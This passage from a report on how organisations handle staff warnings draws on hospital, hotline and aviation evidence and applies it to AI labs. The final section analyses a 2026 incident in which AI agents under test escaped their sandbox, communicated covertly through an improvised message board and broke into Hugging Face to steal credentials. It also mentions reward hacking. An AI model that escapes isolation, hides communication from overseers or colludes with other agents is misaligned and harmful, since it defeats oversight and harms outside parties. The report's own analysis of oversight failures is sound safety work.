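|---|---|---|
| Nurses and midwives | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Physiotherapists, pharmacists and other allied staff | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Doctors | 4.7 | 3.9 |

The difference among doctors could be due to chance, since only 22 took part. The ratings also describe how people think they would feel, and someone who finds a message acceptable may still not wash their hands.

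Lemke and colleagues (2021) observed how team members responded when a colleague spoke up while they were putting a patient under anaesthetic. Listeners gave a brief approval, discussed the point, rejected it or responded with a gesture, such as rolling their eyes. When speakers explained their concern and asked for the listener's view, the two talked more, but the listener was less likely to act on the suggestion. The discussion may have produced good reasons not to act, or the listener may have felt that talking had settled the matter. A lab that measures success by counting replies to warnings would count both cases as successes.

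In the healthcare study closest to Marta's situation, the warning was addressed to a group rather than a named person. Barlow, Morse and colleagues ran 22 simulations at an Australian hospital in which a member of the research team, playing a junior nurse, stopped a group of clinicians at a patient's bedside. An ambulance was coming to take the patient home after a fall, but nobody had arranged any support for her there. The nurse hinted at the problem without saying that the patient should stay. The nurse was polite and wordy in half of the simulations and abrupt in the other half.

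Afterwards the 138 clinicians discussed what had helped or hindered them. One of the most common obstacles was "listening to fix", which meant listening for a task to do before understanding the concern. One nurse was so focused on discharging the patient that the speaker had to repeat herself three times before the nurse stopped to think. A launch manager with eight days left could easily make the same mistake and offer to delete the duplicate files before understanding why they were a concern.

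Some receivers found the polite version clear and respectful, but others didn't realise it was a warning because they expected warnings to sound confrontational. Some receivers said the words "I'm concerned", which the hospital taught as a safety phrase, made them take the nurse more seriously. An agreed phrase lets a sender signal that something is serious without being rude, but it will lose that effect if people use it for everything.

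Several receivers also complained that the nurse had not said what she wanted. ISBAR ends with a recommendation, but CUS and PACE do not require one. Many senders don't have a solution to recommend, but they can still recommend a next step. Marta, for example, can ask the head of evaluations to open the filter's settings and tell her by tomorrow what they show.

Barlow, Watson and colleagues collected 29 accounts of real challenges, and in most of them the person speaking up was more senior than the person being challenged. People challenged by someone more senior described self-doubt and a fear of seeming incompetent. If an executive asks a junior engineer whether the filter worked, the engineer may agree too quickly with what the executive seems to believe.

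Training for receivers, the people who hear a colleague's concern, is at an early stage and largely untested. ANZCA's *Speaking up in the operating room*, from the Australian and New Zealand college of anaesthetists, says that the findings of Long and colleagues led to a questionnaire that helps staff reflect on how they respond. A workshop uses the questionnaire, and organisers are adding the workshop to the instructor course for New Zealand's national team training. Barlow and colleagues recommend that staff rehearse receiving both polite and hostile challenges, assume that the speaker means well and ask questions before trying to fix anything. *Nurses' Communication of Their Critical Thinking, Clinical Reasoning and Clinical Judgement* calls training that prepares receivers "severely lacking". Such training is sensible, but none of these studies compared trained receivers with untrained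 ones.

### Harm to patients and false alarms

The randomised trials described here counted objections or errors in simulated cases. None measured harm to real patients, and improvement on these measures is only a step towards safer care.

In *Speaking up is related to better team performance in simulated anesthesia inductions*, Kolbe, Burtscher and colleagues (2012) watched 31 pairs, each a nurse and a trainee anaesthetist, deal with unexpected events in a simulation. Pairs that spoke up more performed better technically. Speaking up may have improved their work, or more skilled pairs may have noticed more to speak up about.

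A study by Johnson and Kimsey, included in O'Donovan and McAuliffe's review, found that near misses and serious events that needed a full investigation fell markedly after staff took a course. But hospitals learn about near misses largely from staff reports, so fewer recorded near misses can mean safer care or less reporting.

Measuring harm properly would take a very large trial. If 10% of patients suffer harm and better speaking up by staff reduced that to 9.5%, a trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In practice it would need more, because patients on the same ward share staff.

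The trials also didn't test unfounded warnings, because the experimenters planted a real error each time and every objection was therefore correct. Suppose 2% of situations in a lab involve real problems, and staff raise alarms in 30% of those and in 4% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 situations, the lab gets about 45 alarms, of which six are true. If managers start inviting warnings and these rates rise to 82% and 11%, the lab gets about 124 alarms, of which 16 are true. The lab has to check 79 more alarms to find ten more real problems. This is probably worth it if the first check takes an hour, but a lab that invites warnings without assigning people to check them will soon have a backlog.

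Encouraging everyone to watch for mistakes could also make individuals less careful. Okuyama and colleagues cite a small study in which Jeffs and colleagues warned that clinicians may come to rely on teammates to catch their errors. This is diffusion of responsibility again, but among the people doing the work instead of those hearing the warning.

### What differs in a lab

The surgeon and the student were looking at the same tissue, and the student had just learned the rule that the surgeon broke. Marta, by contrast, has a log file that most of her colleagues can't interpret, and she can't open the settings that would settle the question. Medicine also has agreed standards for many decisions, such as which leg to operate on, whereas lab staff may disagree about how much contamination makes a test worthless. Uncertainty made qualified anaesthetists hesitate to speak up in a simulated operation,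 and it is likely to matter more in AI labs.

A warning spoken across an operating table is also hard to miss. The surgeon is clearly the one who should respond, and the student can see whether he has stopped. In a launch chat, Marta can't tell whether silence means refusal, agreement or a muted channel. To use the two-challenge rule, she would need a deadline for replies. She could post today, write to the head of evaluations tomorrow if nobody has replied, and go the day after to someone more senior, whom the lab would have to identify for her.

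Face-to-face techniques mainly address the fear of contradicting someone in the room, which Marta has already got past by posting her warning. Inviting warnings before a launch would still help colleagues who have noticed something and said nothing, and a manager who has asked about problems is at least expecting replies. But the surgical trial counted students as speaking up only if they refused to cut, and Marta has no way to hold back the model herself.

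## Records from hospital escalation routes and company hotlines

The healthcare trials involved only correct warnings, but working hospitals and companies also get false alarms. Those that have a permanent route for warnings often record how many they receive and what happens to them. These records are the best available basis for predicting what would happen if a lab gave Marta a number to call.

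### A team that any nurse can call

Traditionally, a nurse's concern that a patient was getting worse went up through the doctors one rank at a time. According to *Efficacy of a Rapid Response Team on Reducing the Incidence and Mortality*, a nurse at Atieh Hospital in 2008 would write down the problem and call the most junior doctor on the medical team. If the treatment didn't work, that doctor asked the next most senior one for advice. This could repeat several times while the patient got worse.

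With a rapid response team, also called a medical emergency team, staff make a single call instead of working their way up the escalation ladder. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* (Fitzgerald, Sears and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual team as a small group of intensive care doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists, available day and night. Staff don't need the treating doctor's permission to call. They can do so when a measurement such as heart rate crosses a written limit, and many hospitals also let them call just because they are worried.

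Such a team has the time, expertise and authority to act, so one call gets past most of the points where Marta's alarm could stall. At a lab, the team might be two or three people who can open any training log or filter setting, and whom any employee can page.

*Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (MERIT study investigators, 2005) reports the largest trial of the idea, which randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a team (12) or carry on as before (11). Over six months, hospitals with the new teams had 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions, against 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned moves to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with a team and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be chance. The margin of error ran from about 2.4 fewer events per 1,000 admissions to 1.9 more, so the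 trial could not exclude a worthwhile benefit either.

Staff also often didn't call the teams for the patients they were meant to help. Among patients who met the criteria for a call and later went to intensive care, only 30% had a visit from the team. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery*, which reports fewer deaths at a single hospital, notes that staff there called the team 5.6 times as often as staff in MERIT did, after 12 months of preparation instead of four.

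That comparison warrants caution because cardiac arrests and unexpected deaths fell during MERIT in the two groups of hospitals combined. A hospital that introduced a team that year and compared its own figures before and after would probably have credited the team with an improvement that was happening anyway. A lab that opens a hotline and then has a year with few incidents could make the same mistake.

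None of the MERIT trial hospitals with a medical emergency team had dropped it by 2006, according to *Six year audit of cardiac arrests and medical emergency team calls*. Perhaps staff valued the teams for something the trial didn't measure, or managers didn't want to be responsible for closing an emergency service.

### Calls that nobody made

Researchers use the term "afferent limb failure" when a patient meets the criteria for calling the rapid response team but staff call late or not at all. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* divides it into failures to detect the problem, to record it and to act on it. Hospitals can measure failures to act unusually well because nurses write down vital signs whether or not anyone calls the team.

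*Multi-Tiered Observation and Response Charts* examined how often staff made the required calls when patient charts set several levels of response. The charts contained 285 readings serious enough to call the emergency team. In 120 cases, staff had changed the limits for that patient, which can be reasonable for someone whose blood pressure is always low. Of the remaining 165, staff made no call for 66, or 40%. Across all levels, including those that only required calling a more senior nurse, they made no call for 72% of readings.

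The same charts list four occasions on which a nurse was "worried", and all four led to a call. That 100% rate is misleading, because a nurse's worry is usually recorded only if the nurse acts on it, while a high pulse stays on the chart either way. Most concerns in a lab are also recorded only if someone raises them, so a lab that counts only the concerns it received will always look more responsive than it is.

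Even staff who eventually call may have waited. Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues (2016), in *Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team*, found this failure in 22% of 285 calls at a Portuguese hospital.

Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed six Canadian nurses about why they hesitate to escalate, and found that they feared raising a false alarm. The main theme was how complicated nurses made the decision for themselves. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that some nurses feared a reprimand for an unnecessary call or felt they had to ring the patient's own doctor first. Some doctors took a call as a sign that they couldn't manage their patient, so evidently they can mind being bypassed even when nurses have permission to do it. Six interviews can't show how common any of this is, but the reasons resemble those office workers give for keeping quiet.

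### When the team is busy

A call can also fail because the people called don't come. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of a rapid response system* followed a new four-person team at a Nigerian teaching hospital for seven months in 2019. Staff called the team 95 times. Nobody came to 11 of those calls, and the four members never all came to the same one. Those who missed a call said they were busy with other clinical work. When somebody did come, the first person took 13 minutes on average to arrive.

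These clinicians had a clear duty to respond, and the hospital had told staff whom to call, but the clinicians had no time set aside for responding. A lab that makes its head of evaluations responsible for all safety alarms without reducing her other work should expect a similar result in the week before a launch.

The hospital at least knew about the 11 calls because it recorded attendance. In *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, Sørensen and Petersen (2015) went further, recording each patient's outcome 24 hours after the call at a hospital in Copenhagen. They left out 55 of 308 calls because doctors had already decided to limit treatment. Of the rest, they classed 66% as good outcomes. About a third of patients went to intensive care, most of them within four hours. Just over half stayed on the ward, and 44% of those still had abnormal signs the next day.

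A lab could copy this method with little effort. Someone would review each alarm a day or a week later and record whether anyone had checked the claim, what they found and whether the sender had heard back. This would catch alarms that everyone had acknowledged and then dropped.

### How often worry is right

In *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes*, Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) examined 4,634 calls at a private hospital in São Paulo. When a nurse's worry was the only reason for the call, 40% of patients went to intensive care, compared with 50% when the only reason was abnormal vital signs. In each group, 17% of patients needed a medical procedure. These results are relevant to managers who may fear many groundless calls if staff can call just because they are worried.

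Gentil and colleagues suggest that worried nurses may call earlier, which keeps some patients from needing intensive care. Another possible explanation is that worried nurses call about patients who are less ill. The study can't distinguish between the two. Intensive care is also an imperfect measure of who was right, since a patient whom the team treats successfully on the ward may never need it. Still, calls based on worry alone often had good grounds, as the team gave medication to 77% of those patients.

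Hospitals accept many more false alarms when minutes matter. *Survival and long-term outcomes following in-hospital cardiac arrest* reports that 41% of calls to the cardiac arrest team at Bern University Hospital turned out not to involve a life-threatening event. Fainting was the most common medical reason for these calls. The hospital still tells staff to call as soon as possible, because someone who has fainted can look much like someone whose heart has stopped, and a wasted trip does little harm compared with a late one. This is the threshold argument in practice, and a lab whose test is already running on a live network is in a situation more like the arrest team's than like that of Marta, who has eight days.

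### Martha's Rule

England now has the best public record of warnings that bypass the people in charge. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021. Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026) recounts that her family had repeatedly raised concerns about her condition. Under the rule named after her, patients, relatives and staff can ask a different clinical team for an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding. Staff must also ask patients at least once a day how they feel.

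Callers had used the rule more than 19,000 times between September 2024 and July 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *Martha's Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026), and July's 1,678 calls were the highest monthly total so far. NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives the outcomes of the first 13,481:

| What the review found and did | Calls | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
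| Deterioration, and a move to intensive care or other specialist care | 574 | 4% |
| Deterioration, and another change in treatment | 1,930 | 14% |
| Deterioration, but no change in care needed | 1,832 | 14% |
| No acute deterioration, but another clinical concern | 3,340 | 25% |
| No acute deterioration, but a communication problem | 3,360 | 25% |
| No acute deterioration, and some other matter | 2,445 | 18% |

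About one call in five therefore led to a change in treatment for a deteriorating patient. The other calls could still identify real faults. The clinical concerns included 494 about medication and 392 about delayed investigations, and a relative who rings because nobody has explained the plan is reporting a failure of communication, even though the line exists to catch deterioration.

Staff made only 1,937 of the calls, but reviewers found acute deterioration in 1,153 of them (60%), compared with 29% of calls from relatives and 20% of calls from patients. A second team examined the patient, which provides a check on the concern that surveys of managers can't offer. The figures don't show how often the first team had dismissed the concern, and a patient may have got worse between the call and the review. Still, the rule is meant for people who feel nobody is responding, and those who called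 were often right that the patient was deteriorating.

The 60% success rate may partly reflect how rarely staff call. In March 2026 they made 156 calls from 216 hospital sites, fewer than one per site. In the invented lab, checking a claim was worthwhile once it had about a 3% chance of being right. If hospital reviews take similarly little effort, staff who call only when they are fairly sure are calling too rarely. The 60% is an average, though, so some calls must have had a lower chance of being right. A lab where most staff warnings prove correct may have taught people to hold back the ones they are less sure of.

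The calls also picked up patients whom the usual measurements had missed. Hospital staff use an early warning score, which combines signs such as heart rate and temperature, to decide when to escalate. From June 2025, NHS England recorded the score before the call for 2,255 deteriorating patients. For 1,816 of them (81%), it had not been high enough to trigger a review, and 1,248 of these went on to have a transfer or another change in treatment. NHS England warns that the data do not allow a proper comparison between the rule and the score, and some of these patients would have got the same treatment a few hours later without a call. Still, a lab that relies on automatic monitoring has reason to keep a route for people who think something is wrong when every indicator is normal.

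Nobody has yet shown that the rule saves lives across the country, because hospitals introduced it without a control group. A three-year national evaluation began in July 2026. A small pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts, the organisations that run England's public hospitals, had encouraging results. It led to 69 calls in about six months, some of which resulted in urgent surgery or intensive care, and it needed no extra clinical staff.

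As an escalation line becomes better known, it can attract calls it wasn't meant for. An anonymous nurse writing for Patient Safety Learning works at an NHS organisation that has run such a service for six years, first under a local name and now as part of the national scheme. It used to get five to ten calls a month, nearly all from people worried about a patient. As more people learned of Martha's Rule, more rang about waiting times and complaints. Only about one person in three knows of the route, according to The Independent's *The 'life-saving' impact Martha's Rule is having in NHS hospitals* (2026), so many more such calls may follow. The nurse wants the NHS to give those callers somewhere else to go, which seems better than making the line harder to reach. Labs should expect a line for model risks to attract complaints about workload and desk space too, and whoever answers it will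 need somewhere to send them.

### A list without phone numbers

A hospital in New Jersey created its escalation route after a patient was harmed despite warnings from staff. A cardiologist had prescribed dofetilide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, even though the patient's heart tracing showed that it would be dangerous. Nurses and pharmacists objected emphatically, but the cardiologist insisted, and the patient developed a life-threatening heart rhythm. The hospital's review concluded that the root cause was the lack of a clear way for nurses to escalate their concern immediately.

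*Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (Sur, Besa and colleagues, 2025) describes a list of senior people whom staff could contact in turn about a safety concern. Every department head accepted it, and every nursing unit received training. A year later, the researchers began surveying the roughly 1,400 eligible staff and received 128 usable responses.

Of these, 89 had at some time worried that a clinician's actions could harm a patient. More than half of the 89, including some long-serving staff, had hesitated because they didn't know whom to contact beyond that clinician and their own supervisor. About a quarter of respondents had already used the new route, and 79% said they would use it in future. But 47% were unsure how to use it, and over a third had never heard of it.

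One reason may be that the copies on display at nursing stations had no phone numbers. Only the supervisors carried those, so a nurse who wanted to go over her supervisor's head at night would have had to ask the supervisor for the number.

The survey's response rate was about 9%, so these percentages are weak evidence about the whole hospital, and people who ignored the survey may well know even less about the route. The researchers also had no record of actual calls, so nobody can tell whether a nurse has ever used the list for its intended purpose, stopping a prescription. A lab can test its own route more directly by asking ten randomly chosen engineers, on a Sunday, to find the person who could delay a launch and reach them by phone.

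### Freedom to Speak Up guardians

English hospitals have Freedom to Speak Up guardians for concerns that are not about a patient who needs help within the hour. Robert Francis recommended the role in a 2015 review after finding that many NHS staff who raised concerns had suffered for it. A guardian is a named person outside the usual line of management who listens to workers, takes their concerns to someone who can deal with them, watches for reprisals and presses for a reply. Guardians do not normally investigate concerns or decide what to do about them.

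The National Guardian's Office, which trained and supported guardians, counted about 32,000 cases in the year to March 2024 and more than 38,000 the following year. Fewer than a fifth of the 2023–24 cases involved patient safety, and many more were about how colleagues behaved. The increase could reflect more trouble in hospitals or more trust in guardians, and we can't tell which from the count alone.

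In an evaluation published in 2022, Aled Jones and colleagues found that the guardian role differed greatly between hospitals. Some guardians had plenty of protected time, while others fitted the role around another job. As in the Nigerian hospital, appointing someone to the role was not enough.

In July 2025 the government accepted a recommendation from Penny Dash's review to close the National Guardian's Office and move its work elsewhere. The decision did not abolish the guardians in individual hospitals, but a guardian on a hospital's payroll will find it harder to criticise that hospital than an outside body like the Office would.

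Guardians seem better able to reduce staff's fear of speaking up than their sense that it is futile. In the 2024 NHS staff survey, about 62% of staff said they felt safe to speak up about anything that concerned them, but only about half were confident that their organisation would address the concern. So at least 12% felt safe but lacked that confidence, and the true figure is higher if some people were confident but felt unsafe. An intermediary can carry Marta's message to the head of evaluations, protect her from reprisals and ask again on Friday, but someone else still has to open the filter's settings.

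### More reports than anyone can answer

Hospitals also ask staff to file a form whenever something goes wrong or nearly does. The national system that England used for years collected more than two million reports a year. At ten minutes each, reading them would occupy about 200 people full time, not counting the time needed to investigate.

Carl Macrae, who studies safety in healthcare and aviation, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals had copied the wrong part of aviation's system. Airlines and regulators use reports to identify new or puzzling risks for specialists to investigate. Hospitals came to treat a high number of reports as an achievement, and collected far more than they could investigate. Staff who hear nothing back may keep filing forms because the rules require it, which makes the system look healthy.

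Suppose a lab receives 40 alarms a month and has enough people to check 35. After a year, 60 alarms would be waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue would wait more than seven weeks. Marta's alarm would be checked long after the launch. The lab would still be checking 88% of the alarms it received, which would look respectable in an annual report.

Sorting the alarms quickly first helps more than working through them in order. Somebody spends five minutes on each one, asking what would happen if it were true and how soon. Marta's alarm goes to the top because of the launch date. A concern about next year's test design can wait, as long as someone tells the person who raised it. The other solution is to ask for fewer reports. That works for routine mishaps, where the hundredth report of the same fault adds little, but it is dangerous for alarms, because nobody knows in advance which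 one will raise a new problem.

### Company hotlines

Companies' records cover a wider range of complaints than hospitals' do, and most of those complaints have little to do with physical danger. NAVEX, a firm that runs hotlines for thousands of employers, publishes yearly figures. Its 2025 edition shows that the median organisation received 1.57 reports per 100 employees in 2024. At that rate, a lab with 2,000 staff would get about 31 a year, which one competent person could manage. At the median organisation, investigations found evidence for at least part of the claim in 46% of the reports closed.

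Some of the other 54% may also have been true, because investigators also close a report as unsubstantiated when the only witness has left, when the logs no longer exist or when an anonymous sender never answers their questions. Suppose that 60 of 100 reports are true and investigators prove 46 of them, without upholding any false ones. Of the remaining 54, 14 are true, or about one in four. A manager who marks down all 54 senders as unreliable would then distrust 14 people who were right.

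NAVEX regularly finds that companies substantiate fewer anonymous reports than named ones. Anonymous senders may be more careless, but they are also harder to question. It makes sense for a lab to record three outcomes: evidence found, evidence against, and not enough to tell. If the filter's settings show that it removed the biosecurity questions, Marta was mistaken, but if someone has overwritten the settings, there is not enough to tell.

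A high number of reports isn't necessarily a bad sign. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied hotline records from about a thousand American public companies and found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and lower fines. Ethical Systems, a group that promotes research on business ethics, notes that in a 2018 version of the paper, more reporting was not associated with more frequent or severe problems.

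The finding helps answer an executive who wants fewer reports, but it doesn't prove that reports prevent lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage reports and get sued less, and a company can't reduce its legal risk simply by urging staff to file more reports. Lawsuits are also a narrow measure of harm, because a model released on the basis of a worthless test might hurt people without anyone suing.

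### People who got no reply

Hotline statistics are based on reports that a company logged and closed. *Whistleblowing: The Inside Story* (Vandekerckhove, James and West, 2013) instead draws on the records of 1,000 people who had called the advice line of Public Concern at Work, a British charity. Three-quarters said nothing had been done about the wrongdoing. Sixty percent reported no response from management, good or bad. Most had raised the concern once or twice, usually inside their own organisation.

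People seldom ring a charity about a concern that their manager has dealt with, so these figures do not describe workplaces in general. The callers also gave only their own side, and some managers may have acted without telling them. The records do show that these callers complained of silence more often than punishment, although they had every reason to mention punishment. Of the callers, 15% said that their employer had dismissed them. Laws and policies against retaliation would not have helped a caller whose employer had simply not replied.

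### Warnings on cockpit recordings

Callers to an advice line may misremember what they said and how clearly they said it, but cockpit voice recorders capture the conversation itself. *Safety voice and safety listening during aviation accidents* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2021) analysed transcripts from 172 accidents, with more than 14,000 turns of conversation, and coded when crew members raised a safety concern and how the others responded. Somebody had spoken up in all but two of the accidents.

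Airlines had spent decades teaching junior officers to challenge captains, on the theory that silence caused crashes, but the recordings show that crews often voiced a concern and were ignored. Okuyama and colleagues cite research that found a similar pattern in healthcare, where staff who notice a problem often either say nothing or speak up and are ignored. Training only the people who might speak up addresses their silence but doesn't teach others to respond.

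The recordings can't show how often warnings fail, however, because they come only from flights that ended in an accident. Suppose crews run into 1,000 dangerous situations and speak up in 980 of them. In 880 of those, the captain acts on the warning and the plane lands safely, so the recorder tapes over the warning and investigators never hear it. The other 100 warnings fail and the flights end in accidents, as do perhaps two of the flights on which nobody spoke. Investigators would find that crews spoke up before 98% of the accidents, even though about nine in ten warnings had worked.

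### Finding the alarms that left no record

Each of these collections includes only some of the warnings staff raise, so its numbers can look worse when the workplace gets better. Suppose a lab's staff raise 100 well-founded alarms in a year. Colleagues settle 70 of them in chat, the senders give up on 20, and ten go to the hotline. If managers then learn to answer in chat, only the hard cases will still reach the hotline. The share of hotline reports that are substantiated may fall from one year to the next even though the lab is handling warnings better.

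Hospitals get around this problem when they start with patients rather than calls. The MERIT investigators knew which patients had met the criteria and gone to intensive care, so they could count the calls that staff hadn't made. A lab can do the same with its incidents and near misses. For each one, someone searches the chats, emails and tickets from the weeks before to find out who had noticed the problem, whom they told and what reply they got. Hindsight will make some vague remarks look prophetic, so the search should also cover a few launches that went well, and the person judging the old messages shouldn't know which launches those were.

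## The warnings before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The break-in began on July 11. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, is mostly about the agents, but it also mentions several occasions when staff saw part of the problem.

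| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did | Time from the break-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent using an unsanctioned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI doesn't say | About six weeks before |
| June 27 | A security alert, which they traced to a hacking test | Advised that the test need not stop | Two weeks before |
| July 5 | A further alert, after agents had knocked out an internal service | Rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses they knew of | Six days before |
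| July 7 | Nothing new | Resumed testing | Four days before |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual account activity | Began shutting the test down that day | Eight days after |

Monitoring software produced three of these signals, and a team observed the other directly. None of them is clearly an alarm, because OpenAI doesn't say that anyone told the company it was failing to handle a risk. OpenAI's report doesn't mention the clearest alarms, which were emails from two employees to executives.

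Almost everything public about how staff responded to the signals comes from OpenAI. It brought in two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, and nearly all their data came from July 7 to 13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists the effectiveness of OpenAI's own investigation among the questions the groups did not examine. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that OpenAI's report contains essentially none of its employees' reasoning. We therefore don't know why somebody thought on June 27 that the test could safely continue.

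### The team that noticed in May

The message board was an internal software service where agents had started leaving each other notes. The agents were supposed to work separately, and many were not supposed to have internet access. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw agents reaching the internet anyway.

OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whether it told anyone. If the team kept the discovery to itself, there was no warning to answer. If it posted in a channel that the security staff don't read, the warning stalled at the first stage, because nobody who could act saw it. If it told a security engineer who took the discovery for ordinary cheating, the warning stalled at the second stage. Each case would need a different fix, so this is probably the most important gap in OpenAI's account.

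A team that sees models cheat every week might well have mistaken the message board for ordinary cheating. Models often find shortcuts that earn credit without doing the task as intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI says it constantly fights reward hacking and has patched the vast majority of the cases it has observed.

The internet access is harder to excuse because it showed that the isolation had already failed. An alarm about it in May would have been justified even if no break-in had followed in July.

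### The alert on June 27

On June 27, monitoring software flagged a scan of the network inside OpenAI's research environment. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

This alert got further than the signal in May. Somebody saw it, took charge of it and investigated, but it stalled at the decision on whether to stop the test. OpenAI says only that the on-call staff "advised", so we don't know who had the authority to stop it or whether that person heard about the alert.

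The advice is easier to defend than it looks now. Agents are supposed to hack in ExploitGym, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. A normal run might therefore produce alerts about hacking, and an engineer who stopped the test for each one might never finish it. Treating this alert as routine was understandable if staff had already dealt with, say, 40 similar ones that month and all had been harmless, but much less so if it was the first. OpenAI doesn't say how many there had been.

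However, according to OpenAI, the responders linked the activity to agents that were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network, which the test did not call for. Pausing probably had little downside too, since the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to an update to its first statement (OpenAI, 2026). If a day's pause loses one unit and an undetected escape loses 100, the threshold formula from medicine implies that the lab should pause whenever the chance of an escape is above 1%. The responders would then have needed to be very sure that no escape was under way to justify carrying on.

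Even if they were right to let the test run, they could have taken a few minutes to tell a senior colleague what the agents were doing, without delaying anything. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone did, and the timeline at the end of its report includes neither this alert nor the May sighting.

### The repair on July 5

Late on July 4, the agents used the service so heavily that it became unavailable. After an alert on July 5, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline and brought up a rebuilt version about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. On July 6 they told the software's maker about the weakness the agents had used.

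OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on July 8, and they had a new message board later that day.

This response was quick and it was clear who was responsible for it, but the assessment was its weak point. The responders worked out how the agents had taken control of the service and closed that route, but did not realize that agents in separate tests had been helping each other. Agents that share their discoveries can search for another route much faster than one working alone, so closing a single route was less reassuring than it seemed.

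According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post that accompanied the report, the rebuild cleared the message board as a side effect. The responders removed the best evidence of the larger problem from the live system, apparently without recognising it. They kept the old service's storage, which presumably held many of the agents' notes. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone read those notes before testing resumed, who approved the restart, or whether that person knew about the June 27 alert.

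### Recognition on July 19

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't learn of its own agents' role until about a week after the break-in.

The alert that led to the discovery came at 12:03 on July 19. Responders linked it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test at 17:37. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that some of the credentials matched its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on July 21.

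This was the only signal that led to a decision to stop, but the agents kept working for five and a half hours while staff investigated. In that time, the agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from one of OpenAI's own systems. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. On July 19, that would have meant a pause at about 12:33, roughly two hours before the timeline records the theft of the secrets.

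### What leaders did not know

OpenAI explained its July 5 response by saying that the message board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Its blog post makes clear that these leaders handled the July 5 incident. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, gave a similar account on X in August, writing that "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point" and that the investigators' theory that day was very different from what OpenAI knows now. He added that, with hindsight, there was obviously room for improvement.

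The statement covers only leaders. By OpenAI's own account, at least two groups of less senior staff had come across the message board by then. The statement also doesn't rule out that someone tried to tell the leaders. "Not apparent" would be true if they had heard nothing, but also if someone had mentioned the board far down in a ticket that a busy manager skimmed.

It is not entirely clear from OpenAI's account how much the responders understood on June 27. OpenAI says they linked the activity to "an ExploitGym evaluation using Artifactory as an improvised message board" (Artifactory is the software service). This suggests they knew about the message board that day, but OpenAI wrote the sentence two months later and may have included details the responders didn't know. If they did know, the information did not get from the on-call staff to their leaders in the eight days before the next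 alert. Otherwise, only the May team is known to have seen the board, and the June decision looks more reasonable.

Either way, the leaders dealing with the July 5 incident didn't know about the board that colleagues had seen in May. If they had, they could have looked for a replacement board after the rebuild, or kept the tests off until they understood why agents were cooperating. Knowing about it might not have prevented the break-in, because the agents built the new board in a different form, but it would have given the responders a reason to doubt that the repair was enough.

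### The emails to executives

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the break-in. The reporters saw the emails. Business Standard's reprint of the story, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), says the two worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security measures as a result.

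The executives responded to these alarms by overruling them, so reminding managers to reply to their email would have changed nothing.

An assessment of the monitoring seems to be missing. A release date explains why an executive wouldn't want to slow down, but it has no bearing on whether the monitoring was good enough. In the invented case, the head of evaluations had read the filter's output before she turned down Marta's request for a delay, and she could say what it showed. In an equivalent reply, OpenAI's executives would have said what the company was monitoring during tests, what that monitoring could miss and why the company accepted the remaining risk. They may have considered all this without writing it down, but the published accounts give no sign that they did.

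The employees' factual claim looks well-founded even without the break-in as evidence. OpenAI has since said that its monitoring of models' written reasoning had focused more on models its own staff used for coding than on research workloads such as these tests, and this was already the case when the agents got out. Reasonable people might have disagreed in the spring about whether the gap was serious enough to delay a release.

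OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system would have caught the agents' early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This supports the employees, but the assessment favours the current system, because OpenAI already knew what the agents had done and used that knowledge to improve how it searched old logs for similar behaviour. A page also helps only if someone acts on it, and on June 27 the test continued after the alert arrived.

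Nothing published so far connects the emails to the message board. The two employees may have belonged to the team that saw the board in May, or may have written before it existed. It's also unclear which models or what kind of monitoring they had in mind, so we can't tell whether doing what they asked would have stopped the agents.

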